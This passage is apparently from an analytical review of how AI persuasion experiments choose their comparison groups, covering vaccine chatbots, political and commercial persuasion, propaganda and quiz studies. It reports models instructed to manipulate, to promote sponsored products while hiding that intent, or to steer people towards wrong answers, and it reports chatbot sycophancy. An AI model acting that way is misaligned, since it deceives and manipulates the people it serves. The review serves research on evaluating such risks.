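No arm significantly raised the share of parents who reported that their child had received the vaccine. But only 82 parents in the whole trial reported a vaccination by day 45, too few to rule out a useful effect. Compared with no message, the odds of vaccination were 1.57 times as high with the materials and 1.72 times as high with the default chatbot, with intervals running from slightly below 1 to above 3. Parents also needed an appointment, and 45 days may not have been long enough to get one.

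### Minutes with a leaflet, weeks with a chatbot

Another trial used almost the same comparison and favoured the chatbot. *Personalized AI Dialogues and Parents' HPV Vaccine Intent* compared parents in the United States who discussed the HPV vaccine with GPT-4 Turbo to parents who read a brochure from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. Sehgal and colleagues report that the chatbot group's intentions to vaccinate ended about 4 points higher for sons and 3.5 points higher for daughters. However, parents had to spend only one minute with the brochure, while chatbot conversations lasted twelve minutes on average. The estimate therefore includes the effect of up to eleven extra minutes of attention and information.

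Whether this is a flaw depends on the trial's purpose. If parents will talk to a chatbot for twelve minutes but only glance at a brochure, the extra time is one of the chatbot's advantages. Setting the same three-minute minimum for both removes most of that advantage, so the trial mainly compares content and format. Sehgal told Penn Engineering that he wasn't sure all hesitant parents would choose to spend three minutes on a CDC page. Even with the minimum, parents spent about 70 seconds longer with the default chatbot than with the materials.

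The trial's figures show how much willingness to engage could matter. Suppose a share *q* of parents would complete the chat if offered it, a share *r* would read the materials properly, and everyone else would be unaffected. The chatbot then raises average intentions by 12.13*q* points and the materials by 13.48*r*. The chatbot has the larger average effect if *q* is at least 11% larger than *r*, for example 34% instead of 30%. By day 45, *q* would need to be 58% larger, because the chatbot's estimated effect had faded more than that of the materials. Nobody has measured *q* or *r* in this trial's setting, and they could be very different for a link on a clinic's website.

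The most impressive result on HPV vaccination comes from a trial with no leaflet arm. In *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake*, Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied parents of middle school girls in China. The trial was cluster randomized, with whole groups rather than individual parents assigned to each arm. According to Sehgal and colleagues, parents who had access to a GPT-4 chatbot for two weeks were almost four times as likely to book or obtain the vaccine for their daughters as parents who received no intervention. The London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine reports that the chatbot also increased parents' contact with health professionals.

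Sharath Chandra Guntuku, the senior researcher on the Penn trial, told Penn Engineering that "comparing a chatbot to nothing isn't really a fair test." The article adds that standard materials might have had a similar effect in China, and the Chinese trial can't rule that out. But going two weeks without an intervention is very different from going a few minutes without a message in a survey. Parents in the Chinese control group could still ask a doctor, search the web or read available leaflets. The comparison gives a useful estimate of the effect of adding a chatbot to the sources parents already had, but it doesn't show whether handing out more leaflets would have been as effective and cheaper.

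The two trials also differed in country, length and outcome. Their different results on vaccination can't be put down to the comparison arms alone.

### A search engine as the comparison

People with a political question can rarely turn to an official leaflet, but they can search the web. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) asked 1,147 UK residents to research two of four issues: climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy. Some participants used a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral) and others used a search engine. Everyone rated their agreement with 16 statements, half true and half false, before and after the research. The chatbots in this main experiment had no instructions to persuade.

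The study uses the issues a participant did not research as a control and the search group as a benchmark. People who used a chatbot came to believe more true statements and fewer false ones than they did on unresearched issues, so the UK AI Security Institute, where many of the researchers work, could report that chatbots left people better informed. But chatbots and search had almost the same effect. On the scale of the statistical model, researching an issue improved the accuracy of beliefs by 0.26, and the gap between chatbots and search was 0.02 (95% interval −0.09 to 0.13). Chatbot users spent about 18 minutes on the two issues, and search users spent about 20.

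Luettgau and colleagues go further and treat the two methods as practically equivalent, but their data are compatible with a moderate advantage for either method as well as with equal performance. They decided in advance that any difference between −0.05 and 0.05 was negligible, and they point out that their interval covers this entire range. To establish equivalence, the interval should fit inside the range. Theirs extends well beyond it on both sides, and its upper end is half as large as the whole benefit of researching an issue.

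The study mainly measured knowledge, so its results on persuasion need particular care. In a further experiment with 1,711 participants, the researchers instructed GPT-4o to argue for a randomly chosen side and found no difference from ordinary GPT-4o in the accuracy of people's beliefs. The persuasive instruction may still have had an effect, because the published analysis has no term for the side that the model took. If the model pushed some people towards a claim and others away from it, much of the effect would cancel out in the average. The result therefore doesn't contradict the attitude changes of 8 points or more that Hackenburg and colleagues found with persuasive instructions.

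Political attitudes were a secondary outcome. After researching an issue, people agreed more with progressive statements about it and less with conservative ones, and the shift was about the same size whether they used a chatbot or a search engine. It therefore probably came from the information available on these issues, or from the act of researching them, rather than from anything peculiar to chatbots. Without the search group, the chatbots could have been compared only with unresearched issues, and a reader might have blamed the shift on political bias in the models.

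This comparison is becoming harder to run. Luettgau and colleagues note that most search engines now show AI-written summaries and that the newest chatbots search the web. In future studies, people assigned to use a search engine may therefore also be reading AI-written text.

### A neutral assistant as the comparison

Unlike a persuasive chatbot, a search engine neither converses nor argues. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) separated these two differences by adding a chatbot that did not argue. The 2,012 participants, all frequent readers of e-books, browsed a real catalogue and chose a book to receive after the study. The researchers had randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored without telling participants.

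The random marking of books as sponsored provides a built-in control. Without promotion, people would choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time, whatever their tastes. The table shows how often people chose a sponsored book in each arm and how accurately they could identify the promoted books afterwards. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero for accuracy.

| Arm | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in identifying sponsored books |
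|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books ranked higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books shown first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot instructed to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot instructed to persuade and hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The total effect in the persuasive chatbot condition was 41.2 percentage points (61.2% against the 20% expected by chance). Ranking sponsored books higher in a search engine added 2.4 points, replacing the search engine with a neutral chatbot added 4.4, and instructing the chatbot to persuade added 34.4. Only the last step was statistically significant. If the researchers had compared the persuasive chatbot only with the search engine, they would have found a gap of 38.8 points without knowing how much came from having a conversation. By including the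 neutral chatbot, they could attribute most of that gap to the instruction to persuade and little to the conversation itself.

Both comparison arms promoted sponsored books by placing them prominently. That makes the search arm a realistic benchmark for an advertiser who already pays for a higher ranking. It was also easy to beat, because the higher ranking hardly changed anyone's choice. An advertisement written to sell a particular book might have done better, which would have narrowed the gap between the chatbot and traditional advertising.

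After choosing a book, participants could exchange it for $1. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no clear difference between the arms. The persuasive chatbot changed which book people picked, but there was no sign that they valued it less than people in the other arms valued theirs. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the persuasive arms and about 1 point in the search arm.

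### One-sided information without an AI

The information that an AI is compared with is not always neutral. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) built this into their experiments for Google DeepMind, which develops Gemini, in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. Their 10,101 participants in the US, the UK and India considered a public policy, a choice between two investment funds or a choice between two dietary supplements. A third then learned more by turning over static information cards. The rest talked for at least five turns with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden instruction to promote one option. The model also had instructions to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt, in one AI arm and not to deceive in the other.

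The researchers selected cards that favoured one side, so the cards, which they call a control condition, are a benchmark. In the policy experiments the cards appeared to summarize opinions from top Google results, and in the supplement experiments they contained invented focus group reviews.

In the policy and investment experiments, both AI arms changed people's beliefs more often than the cards did. They also made people more willing to sign a petition in the policy experiments and more likely to stake bonus money on their chosen strategy in the investment experiments. In the supplement experiments, the AI with manipulative instructions was better than the cards at getting people to switch sides, but the other AI was worse than the cards at strengthening a preference that people already had.

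Akbulut and colleagues report their results as odds ratios, which divide the odds of an outcome in an AI arm by the odds in the card arm. They call a ratio of 1 "the point of no effect", but it means only that the AI and the cards did equally well, and both could have been persuasive. Every group in the experiments received further information, so the results can't show how much the cards influenced people. The poor result for one AI arm on supplements could mean that the AI had little influence or that the focus group reviews were very influential. This gap is important in a study meant to assess whether a model is dangerous, because comparison with persuasive cards can make a strongly persuasive model look safe.

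### What would have happened otherwise

Ben Tappin, who worked on the large UK experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, argues in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* (2026) that the effect of using a chatbot depends on the counterfactual, meaning what the person would otherwise have done. The same use can be harmful compared with one alternative and beneficial compared with another, so the choice of comparison arm can change the direction of an effect as well as its size. He argues that research on how chatbots affect society therefore has to compare them with whatever people would have been doing instead.

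His main example is a study in *Science* on sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with and flatter their users. The study found that chatbots endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, but the humans were mostly strangers on Reddit and advice columnists. Someone who has quarrelled with a colleague is more likely to complain to a spouse or a friend, who may well take her side more readily than a chatbot would. In one of the study's experiments, the non-sycophantic alternative was an AI instructed to regard the user's behaviour as unjustified, which few friends would do.

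For political persuasion, Tappin says the relevant alternative is whatever the campaign would have done without a chatbot, which might be to reach the same voters with an advertisement, an email or a canvasser, or not to reach them at all. He adds that far fewer people may agree to a five-minute political conversation with an AI than will watch a 30-second advertisement. A chatbot that is more persuasive per person could therefore change fewer minds in total than an advertisement.

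The choice of alternative also has legal consequences. The European Union's AI Act prohibits manipulative AI techniques that lead people to "a decision that they would not have otherwise taken" and cause significant harm. Tappin finds that neither the Act nor its guidelines specify what "otherwise" refers to. It could be no AI, a different version of the same AI, or the other information available at the time. In the supplement experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, the verdict on the same model could depend on whether it is compared with no further information or with one-sided cards.

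Tappin's principle is hard to dispute, but it doesn't imply that a leaflet or a search engine is the right comparison, because for many people the realistic alternative is no information at all. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of people's real conversations with language models, suggests that people bring chatbots requests that might otherwise have gone to search engines, government websites, human helpers "or nowhere at all". A parent who would never have opened the CDC's page misses nothing by talking to a chatbot instead, so the realistic comparison for her is the no-message group.

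Alternatives also vary from person to person, so the average benefit of a chatbot depends on how common each one is:

average added effect = effect of the AI − sum over alternatives of (share of people × effect of that alternative)

Every effect in this formula is relative to no message. Suppose that a share *p* of the parents offered the default chatbot would otherwise have read the official materials for three minutes, and the rest would have read nothing. Using the immediate figures from the HPV trial, the chatbot's added effect is 12.13 − 13.48*p* points. If one parent in ten would have read the materials, the chatbot adds 10.8 points. If half would have, it adds 5.4 points. The benefit disappears only when *p* reaches 90%. The calculation assumes that both groups of parents respond alike. This is doubtful, because people who avoid leaflets about vaccines may also be harder to persuade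 in a chat.

The shares in this formula are rarely known. Luettgau and colleagues surveyed 2,499 UK adults just after the 2024 general election and found that 54% had used television to follow politics in the previous four weeks, 29% internet search and 9% chatbots. These figures don't show which source a chatbot user would have turned to without the chatbot. Tappin acknowledges the difficulty and suggests methods from research on social media, such as time-use diaries and experiments in which people give up a service for a while. He also warns that the alternatives themselves change as AI spreads, because the friend someone would have called may now be busy talking to a chatbot.

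A trial can handle this uncertainty by including both a no-message group and a same-topic group, as the HPV trial did. Readers can then use their own estimate of *p* and revise it when better evidence appears. Researchers can also leave the comparison group free to do whatever they normally would, over a period long enough for them to do it. The Chinese vaccination trial came close to this with its two weeks without an intervention. The alternatives then occur in their natural proportions, so nobody has to guess the shares. But this gives researchers only a single average, and they can't tell which alternatives the AI improved on unless they also record what people in the group read and whom they asked.

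## Human-written messages as the benchmark

For many campaigns, the realistic alternative to an AI-written message is still one written by a person. The result of comparing the two depends on the writer as much as on the model. If the AI's text moves opinion by *a* points compared with a control and the human's text moves it by *h*, a one-point drop in *h* increases the difference *a* − *h* as much as a one-point rise in *a*.

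### Level with laypeople, ahead of a placebo

Bai, Voelkel and colleagues ran three experiments with 4,829 Americans in late 2022, reported in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (2025). Participants rated their support for a policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading a message. The first experiment was about banning smoking in public places and the second about banning assault weapons. In both, some participants read a layperson's message and others read one by GPT-3 or its successor GPT-3.5. A third group read an AI message that another person had picked from a set of five, and a placebo group read about an unrelated topic, such as the history of skiing. The table gives the differences in points, with 95% confidence intervals.

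| Comparison | Smoking ban | Assault weapons ban |
|---|---|---|
| AI message minus placebo | 3.62 (1.92 to 5.32) | 1.81 (0.69 to 2.93) |
| Human message minus placebo | 3.36 (1.67 to 5.05) | 2.35 (1.23 to 3.47) |
| Human-picked AI message minus placebo | 5.04 (3.26 to 6.82) | 2.35 (1.23 to 3.46) |
| AI message minus human message | 0.26 (−1.60 to 2.12) | −0.52 (−1.74 to 0.70) |

The third experiment had no human messages. Across four other policies, including a carbon tax and paid parental leave, AI messages raised support by 3.15 points compared with a placebo.

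The near-zero differences in the last row coexist with clear effects against the placebo, so both kinds of message did persuade people.

The estimate in the last row is also less precise than "similarly effective" might suggest. If we take the human effect on the smoking ban as 3.36 points, the interval runs from an AI about half as persuasive as the laypeople to one about 60% more persuasive. Bai and colleagues also report Bayes factors above 20 in favour of no difference, meaning that their data are more than 20 times as likely under "no difference" as under the alternative they tested. But a Bayes factor depends on how large a difference the alternative allows for, and these results are still compatible with a gap of a point in either direction.

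AI and human messages can also be equally persuasive on average for different reasons. Readers rated the writers of the AI messages as better informed, more logical and less angry, and the human writers as more inclined to tell stories. The messages might not have been equally persuasive to an audience that cares more for stories than for statistics.

### The people behind the benchmark

The laypeople in these experiments came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys. For the smoking ban, only people who already leaned towards the ban could take part. They received the same instruction as the model, to try their best to write a persuasive message of about 200 words, and had to write at least 125. The writer of the most persuasive message would win $100, which was worth an average of $2 to each of the 50 writers.

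This is a reasonable effort to motivate amateurs, but they wrote less than the model. Their messages on the smoking ban averaged 158 words and the AI's averaged 189, which leaves the AI room for another fact or two. Researchers should match the lengths if they want to compare the quality of the writing. They might prefer to leave them unmatched if they want to know what happens when a campaign replaces volunteers with a model, since the model can write more at no extra cost.

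Professional persuaders should be harder to beat than laypeople. *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* (Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) used 18 messages from eight political consultants at US firms. The consultants wrote for and against three propositions: that US elections are rigged, that deportations are a good solution to illegal immigration, and that vaccine mandates are a good response to pandemics. They received almost the same instruction as the laypeople, with a limit of 200 words. The researchers then asked GPT-4 for messages of around 187 words, the consultants' average. A control group read nothing, and 4,955 people took part.

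In some messages, GPT-4 imitated a Democrat or a Republican, which made little difference overall. The table shows how many points more persuasive GPT-4 was than the consultants when it did not role-play. An asterisk marks a difference significant at the 5% level.

| Issue | Left-leaning message | Right-leaning message |
|---|---|---|
| Rigged elections | 0.86 | 4.14* |
| Deportations | −0.07 | 3.39* |
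| Vaccine mandates | 1.49 | 6.27* |

GPT-4 had a clear advantage only on right-leaning messages, where it led the consultants by an average of 4.6 points, compared with 0.8 on left-leaning ones. All the consultants were Democrats, so Hackenburg and colleagues checked whether they had put less effort into arguing against their own side. The consultants' right-leaning messages were as long as their left-leaning ones, but length is a crude measure of effort, and they may also have been worse at making a case they didn't believe. The left-leaning results, where the two were about level, are a better guide to how GPT-4 compares with an expert who believes in the cause.

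The small number of writers makes this result less certain than nearly 5,000 participants might suggest. Messages differ in quality, and the study had three consultant messages for each side of each issue. If σ is the standard deviation of true persuasiveness among messages by the same kind of writer, then the choice of messages alone adds

σ² / (number of AI messages) + σ² / (number of human messages)

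to the variance of the estimated difference. Suppose σ is 2 points for both kinds. With three messages on each side, the difference could easily be off by 3 points in either direction because of which messages happened to be in the study. With 50 on each side, as in the smoking experiment, the margin shrinks to 0.8 points. Recruiting more readers does nothing to reduce it.

The task was also unusual for professionals. Consultants may be more used to writing slogans, speeches and debate replies than short essays, and they may work in teams for weeks. An expert writing alone to an academic's brief could be less persuasive than the same expert at work. *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* pools studies, so it also averages over human benchmarks of very different strength.

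### Real propaganda and the selection of texts

The propaganda experiment described earlier comes from *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* by Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024). To avoid artificial writing tasks, the study used six articles published by covert campaigns that were likely backed by Russia or Iran. In December 2021, 8,221 US adults each rated the main claims of four articles without reading anything about them, as a control. They then rated the claims of the other two after reading either the original article or a GPT-3 version.

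GPT-3 is many generations old, so its results are of historical interest, but the experiment is still the best illustration of how selection affects a comparison with human texts. GPT-3 wrote three articles on each topic. The researchers then simulated several ways a person could improve the output.

| What people read | Agreed with the claim | Compared with real propaganda |
|---|---|---|
| No article | 24.4% | −23.0 points |
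| Real propaganda | 47.4% | – |
| All GPT-3 articles | 43.5% | −3.9 |
| GPT-3 articles that made the intended claim | 45.6% | −1.8 |
| All GPT-3 articles from improved prompts | 46.4% | −1.0 |
| Best of three per topic from improved prompts | 52.7% | +5.3 |

GPT-3 is slightly less persuasive than the propagandists, equally persuasive or more persuasive, depending on the row. The fourth row involves very little selection. Someone read all 18 articles and removed two that missed the point, as any editor would.

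The last row needs more caution because the researchers chose the "best" articles using the same survey answers that they used to measure persuasiveness. Even if all three articles on a topic were equally good, one would score highest by chance. If readers were spread evenly, each article had roughly 390, and picking the highest-scoring of three equally good articles would add about 2 points on average. The real gain from selection is therefore probably smaller than the 6.3-point difference between the last two rows. Testing the chosen articles on new readers would have given an unbiased estimate.

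The human side also had no selection, because each topic had only one real article. A propagandist who can test three AI drafts can also test three human drafts, at a higher cost. To find out whether AI or human writing is better, a researcher has to apply the same selection rule to both. An unequal comparison is still useful for studying cost, since a model can produce a hundred drafts for less than a person charges for one.

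Selecting messages by judgement improves persuasiveness less than selecting them by results. In the smoking and gun experiments, people each chose the most promising of five AI messages. The chosen messages were 0.94 points more persuasive than unselected AI messages, with an interval from −0.01 to 1.88.

GPT-3 had another advantage because the improved prompts contained the exact claim that participants would later rate, whereas the propagandists had written for their own purposes and sometimes made several points in one article. Goldstein and colleagues recognized that their procedure might favour GPT-3 and also asked readers about trustworthiness and style, on which GPT-3 did at least as well as the propaganda. Only about half of the readers thought the real propaganda was well written, so it is a weak benchmark for writing skill, though it fairly represents what the campaigns were publishing.

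### OpenAI's test against Reddit replies

OpenAI used to grade its models' persuasiveness partly by comparing them with members of r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The company collected human replies from the forum, had its models answer the same kind of post, and asked raters how persuasive each reply was. OpenAI's *o3-mini system card*, a safety report on a model from early 2025, gives o3-mini a "Medium" score for persuasion and concludes that the model does not outperform top human writers. All Global News' *OpenAI Used Reddit to Test AI Persuasion Techniques* quotes the card as placing three OpenAI models "within the top 80-90th percentile of humans".

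The percentile is the chance that raters prefer a randomly chosen AI reply to a randomly chosen human one. A model at the 85th percentile wins 85 of 100 such pairings. This does not make it 85% more persuasive, and because the percentile depends only on rank, it doesn't measure how far anyone's opinion moved. Suppose the average human reply would shift opinion by 2 points. If human replies differ little, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, a reply at the 85th percentile shifts opinion by 2.5 points. If they differ a lot, with a standard deviation of 3 points, a reply at the same percentile shifts it by about 5.

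The human writers were also an easy benchmark to beat. Reddit commenters have no fee, deadline or required length, and a random sample of their replies includes careless ones. Even if a model reached the 95th percentile, OpenAI's threshold for clearly superhuman performance, one in twenty random comments would still be more persuasive than the model.

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) raises the more serious objection that OpenAI relied on raters' judgments of how persuasive a message seems, which earlier research has found rarely correlate with how much it changes attitudes. OpenAI's test could therefore have ranked the models correctly as writers of impressive replies but been a poor measure of their power to change minds. Anthropic's 2024 study avoided this problem by asking readers for their own opinion before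 and after each argument.

OpenAI stopped using persuasion scores to classify its models' risk in April 2025. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the policy that links such classifications to safeguards, now tracks three areas of capability, none of which is persuasion. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Fortune (2025) reported that some critics objected to the removal. A company that measures persuasion only through cases of misuse has no comparison arm, and it will learn that a model is more persuasive only after people have started using it.

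### Chatbots against campaign videos

Because a political campaign is more likely to pay for a video than for a 200-word essay, Chen and colleagues compared chatbots with existing campaign material. Their first experiment, with 5,198 participants, was about whether undocumented immigrants should qualify for in-state college tuition. One group talked with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, another watched a three-minute video of a teacher describing students who could not afford college, and a placebo group watched an unrelated video.

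The researchers tried to make both the chatbot and the video persuasive. They chose the video because it had worked well in an earlier study, and they based the chatbot's instructions on training materials from successful canvassing experiments. On a five-point scale, the chatbot raised support by 0.36 points and the video by 0.35. Five weeks later, the effects were 0.21 and 0.20.

A second experiment compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 30- to 60-second advertisements on immigration, transgender rights and the minimum wage. The share of people who supported the promoted position was practically the same in both arms, and the advertisements did slightly better on the five-point scale, by 0.06 points. The paper has since appeared in the *Journal of Experimental Political Science*, and *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) reports the same conclusions from the published version.

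These results suit a campaign manager who has to choose between the two products. They don't show whether AI or humans argue better, because the author and the format change together. The difference between the arms splits into three steps:

M(AI chat) − M(human video)
= [M(AI chat) − M(AI text)]
\+ [M(AI text) − M(human text)]
\+ [M(human text) − M(human video)]

The three steps are, in order, the effects of conversation, authorship, and replacing a face and a voice with print. The experiments show only that these effects add up to about zero. Claude might have written better than the teacher but lost that advantage because people respond more to a teacher on screen, or it might have written worse and made up for it by answering objections. A group that read the teacher's story as text would have helped separate these explanations.

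The placebo video also resembles the campaign video more than it resembles the chat, so the estimated effect of the chatbot still includes any nonspecific effect of chatting.

Chen and colleagues also estimated costs, and the benchmark again depends on an assumption. They priced an online video advertisement at 5 cents per view. They counted only 1% of the 5-percentage-point gain in support that remained after several weeks, because viewers outside a survey pay less attention. This gives $100 per persuaded voter. For chatbots they counted the full 5 points, at $2.39 to $3.68 per conversation, which gives $48 to $74 per persuaded voter.

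The 1% figure was the lowest estimate from 12 experts the researchers surveyed. The median expert expected 14%, which would lower the advertisement's cost to about $7 per voter, far below the chatbot's. The researchers acknowledge that they made cautious assumptions about the videos and generous ones about the chatbots. Their conclusion that videos were easier to use on a large scale is better supported. Of the 8,253 people who saw an advertisement offering $1 for a chat, only 73 wrote at least two messages to the chatbot.

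Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, repeated the comparison in August 2025 with four newer models and 12,988 participants. On immigration, a short human video raised the share of supporters by 13.5 percentage points, close to the 13 points for the teacher's video in the earlier study. The chatbots raised it by 20.3 points on average, and all four beat the video.

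The human benchmark thus stayed almost constant while the chatbots improved, which is a good reason to reuse the same kind of benchmark when comparing generations of models. But the instructions had also changed, and the median chatbot wrote 614 words per conversation, more than twice as many as before, so some of the gain may have come from writing more.

The evidence on the minimum wage is weaker because a technical fault replaced the human video with a blank page. The researchers instead used the video's effect from their earlier study, 9.7 points, and adjusted it to 5.9 to account for differences between the two samples. The chatbots' effect was 13.6 points, so their lead is 7.7 points with the adjustment and 3.9 without it. The researchers describe the differences in participants' measured characteristics as small, yet adjusting for them accounts for half of the 7.7-point lead.

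The researchers left the human arm out of a second experiment, in November 2025, reasoning that earlier models had already outperformed it. They could still rank the new models against one another and compare them with a placebo, but any claim about the models' lead over human campaigners has to rely on a human figure from another study.

### The author and the author readers imagine

Most of these experiments did not tell readers who had written the text. In the gun experiment, about 94% of people who read an AI message thought a human had written it, nearly the same share as among readers of human messages. In the consultant study, a year later, 22% of participants named an AI as the likely author. The share was 25% among those who had read only human messages, so readers had become more suspicious of all text without getting better at spotting AI text.

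Since readers held much the same beliefs about the author in both arms, comparisons like these mainly measure the effect of the words. They don't show what would happen if readers knew an AI had written one of the texts, as they would under labeling laws.

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) varied the stated author of a message while keeping its text the same. In July 2024, 1,601 Americans read a message by GPT-4o about one of four policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. One group was told that an expert AI model wrote the message, another that a human policy expert did, and a third was told nothing about the author. Support rose by 9.74 points on average. Because there was no control group for this figure, it may include some change that the messages did not cause, but this matters less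 for the comparison between labels.

People who saw the AI label moved 1.04 points less than those who saw the human label (interval −2.89 to 0.80). The difference between the AI label and no label was 0.11 points (interval −1.73 to 1.96). An AI label could therefore reduce a message's effect by almost a third compared with a human label, or not reduce it at all. Gallegos and colleagues consider the unlabelled group the better comparison for a labelling law, because human texts would usually carry no label.

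Of the participants told that an AI wrote the text, 95% believed it, as did 89% of those told that a human wrote it. Excluding the doubters widened the gap between the two labels to 1.82 points, just short of significance. But this removed 74 people from the human-label group and only 29 from the AI-label group, and people who doubt that a human wrote a text may differ from people who doubt that an AI did. The analysis of all participants avoids this problem.

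The first experiment by Chen and colleagues found a similar result for conversations. Half of its chatbots claimed to be human and half said they were AI, and the estimated difference in persuasiveness was zero, with a margin of about 0.07 on the five-point scale.

These findings cover only some kinds of text. Gallegos and colleagues asked GPT-4o for messages based on evidence and expert opinion, on issues where few people had firm views. Learning that the source is a machine matters little for a statistic but undermines a moving personal story. Gallegos and colleagues expect a larger penalty for AI text that sounds more human. Older participants in their study already responded less well to messages labeled as AI-written than to those labeled as human-written.

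No experiment described here varied both the real and the stated author of a written message. That would take four groups, with human and AI texts each shown under both labels. Without such an experiment, the best available estimate of how persuasive openly AI-written text is compared with openly human-written text comes from adding the effect of wording in one study to the effect of labels in another. Those studies covered different issues and used different models.

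## Live human persuaders as the benchmark

A chatbot can reply to participants and a fixed written message can't, so comparing the two gives the chatbot an advantage that a person in conversation would also have. Using a live person as the comparison removes this advantage, because both persuaders can reply to the participant. The difference then depends heavily on who the human persuaders are, though headlines tend to call them all "humans". Researchers have used ordinary survey participants, crowd workers with a small bonus, professional canvassers and world champion debaters.

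### Debating another participant

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had 900 people debate either GPT-4 or another person online over several short rounds. In half of the conditions, the opponent received some demographic data about the participant. GPT-4 with these data was more persuasive than a human 64.4% of the time.

The 64% figure is converted from an odds ratio. The odds that a participant ended the debate in closer agreement with their opponent were 1.81 times as high when the opponent was GPT-4 as when it was a human, and 1.81 / (1 + 1.81) is 0.644. The 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from 1.26 to 2.61, which corresponds to a win rate between 56% and 72%. The calculation leaves out ties, meaning pairs of debates in which GPT-4 and the human were equally persuasive. If 30% of pairs were ties, GPT-4 would have won only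 45% of all pairs. Scimex's press summary, *Could ChatGPT be more persuasive than people?*, reports that GPT-4 was more persuasive 64% of the time without mentioning that ties are excluded.

The human opponents had no special reason to try hard. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2026) lists the debate experiment, which Salvi also co-authored, among earlier studies that did not reward people for persuading successfully.

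All 12 conditions of the experiment included an opponent, so the results can't show whether the human debaters changed anyone's opinion, or by how much.

*On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), a preprint, reports that GPT-4 was clearly more persuasive than humans only when it had personal data. Without such data it was still ahead, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.31), so it might have been only as persuasive as a stranger with no reward for persuading.

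### Quiz partners with a bonus

Liu and colleagues wanted more motivated human persuaders as their benchmark. In February 2025 they recruited 1,242 people in the United States, 888 as quiz takers and 354 as persuaders. Each quiz had ten questions, each with two possible answers. Some were trivia, such as whether the *Beagle* was Darwin's ship, and others asked for forecasts, such as whether a share index would rise. For each question, the researchers secretly told the persuader to steer the quiz taker towards either the right or the wrong answer.

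Everyone earned £5 for about half an hour. The 50 most persuasive persuaders received another £10 each, an average of £1.41 across all 354 persuaders. Quiz takers could win bonuses for accuracy, so they had a reason to resist bad advice.

Quiz takers gave the answer their persuader wanted 67.5% of the time when the persuader was Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 59.9% when the persuader was human. These compliance rates are hard to interpret by themselves because people would have given many of those answers anyway. The experiment therefore included 180 people who took the quiz without a persuader. The table shows the percentage of correct answers in each arm, with the change from the solo quiz in brackets.

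| Arm | Persuader argued for the right answer | Persuader argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Solo quiz | 70.2 | 70.2 |
| Human persuader | 78.0 (+7.8) | 62.4 (−7.8) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4 (+12.2) | 55.1 (−15.1) |

When the advice was truthful, compliance was 88.6% with Claude and 85.1% with humans. The solo arm shows that participants would have answered most of those questions correctly without a persuader, so these rates overstate both persuaders' influence and understate the difference between them. Compared with the solo arm, Claude's truthful advice raised accuracy about 1.5 times as much as the humans' did, and its deceptive advice lowered accuracy almost twice as much.

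The solo arm is an imperfect control because people on their own could move to the next question after 20 seconds, while those with a partner had to wait at least two minutes. The extra time to think might have improved answers whatever the partner said. The results with human persuaders suggest that it made little difference. If the extra time added *t* points to accuracy, and persuasion added *p* points when truthful and subtracted *p* when deceptive, the changes would be *t* + *p* and *t* − *p*. They were +7.8 and −7.8, so *t* would be zero. This assumes that truthful and deceptive persuasion are equally powerful, which is doubtful when people already know most of the answers, because truthful persuasion then has less room to improve accuracy.

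The solo results also show which questions left little room for persuasion. When Liu and colleagues excluded the 12 questions that more than 90% of solo participants had answered correctly, Claude's lead in deceptive persuasion remained, but its lead in truthful persuasion shrank from 3.5 to 2.7 points and was no longer significant.

The format favoured fast writers, because persuaders had at most three minutes per question and often had to argue about a subject they had only just seen. Claude wrote about 70 words per question and the human persuaders about 14. A £10 prize can motivate people to try harder, but it can't raise their typing speed fivefold.

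The length of the quiz also affected the result. Claude began about 13 points ahead of the human persuaders in compliance and lost roughly one point with each further question, while the human persuaders' performance stayed level. A three-question quiz would have produced a larger average lead, and a thirty-question quiz might have produced none. The decline came mainly from deceptive persuasion, because people who had resisted Claude's wrong advice became more sceptical of what it told them next.

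### What the revision changed

The paper first appeared in 2025 as *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*. The 2026 revision replaced the title's unqualified claim with the words "When" and "Why", largely because of a second experiment with another model, DeepSeek v3.

That experiment assigned 374 people to DeepSeek and 185 to a solo quiz, but it had no human persuaders. To compare DeepSeek with humans, Liu and colleagues had to use the human persuaders from the first experiment. The two experiments shared only the trivia questions and a set of questions with made-up wrong answers. Compliance on these questions was as follows.

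| Persuader | All shared questions | Truthful | Deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
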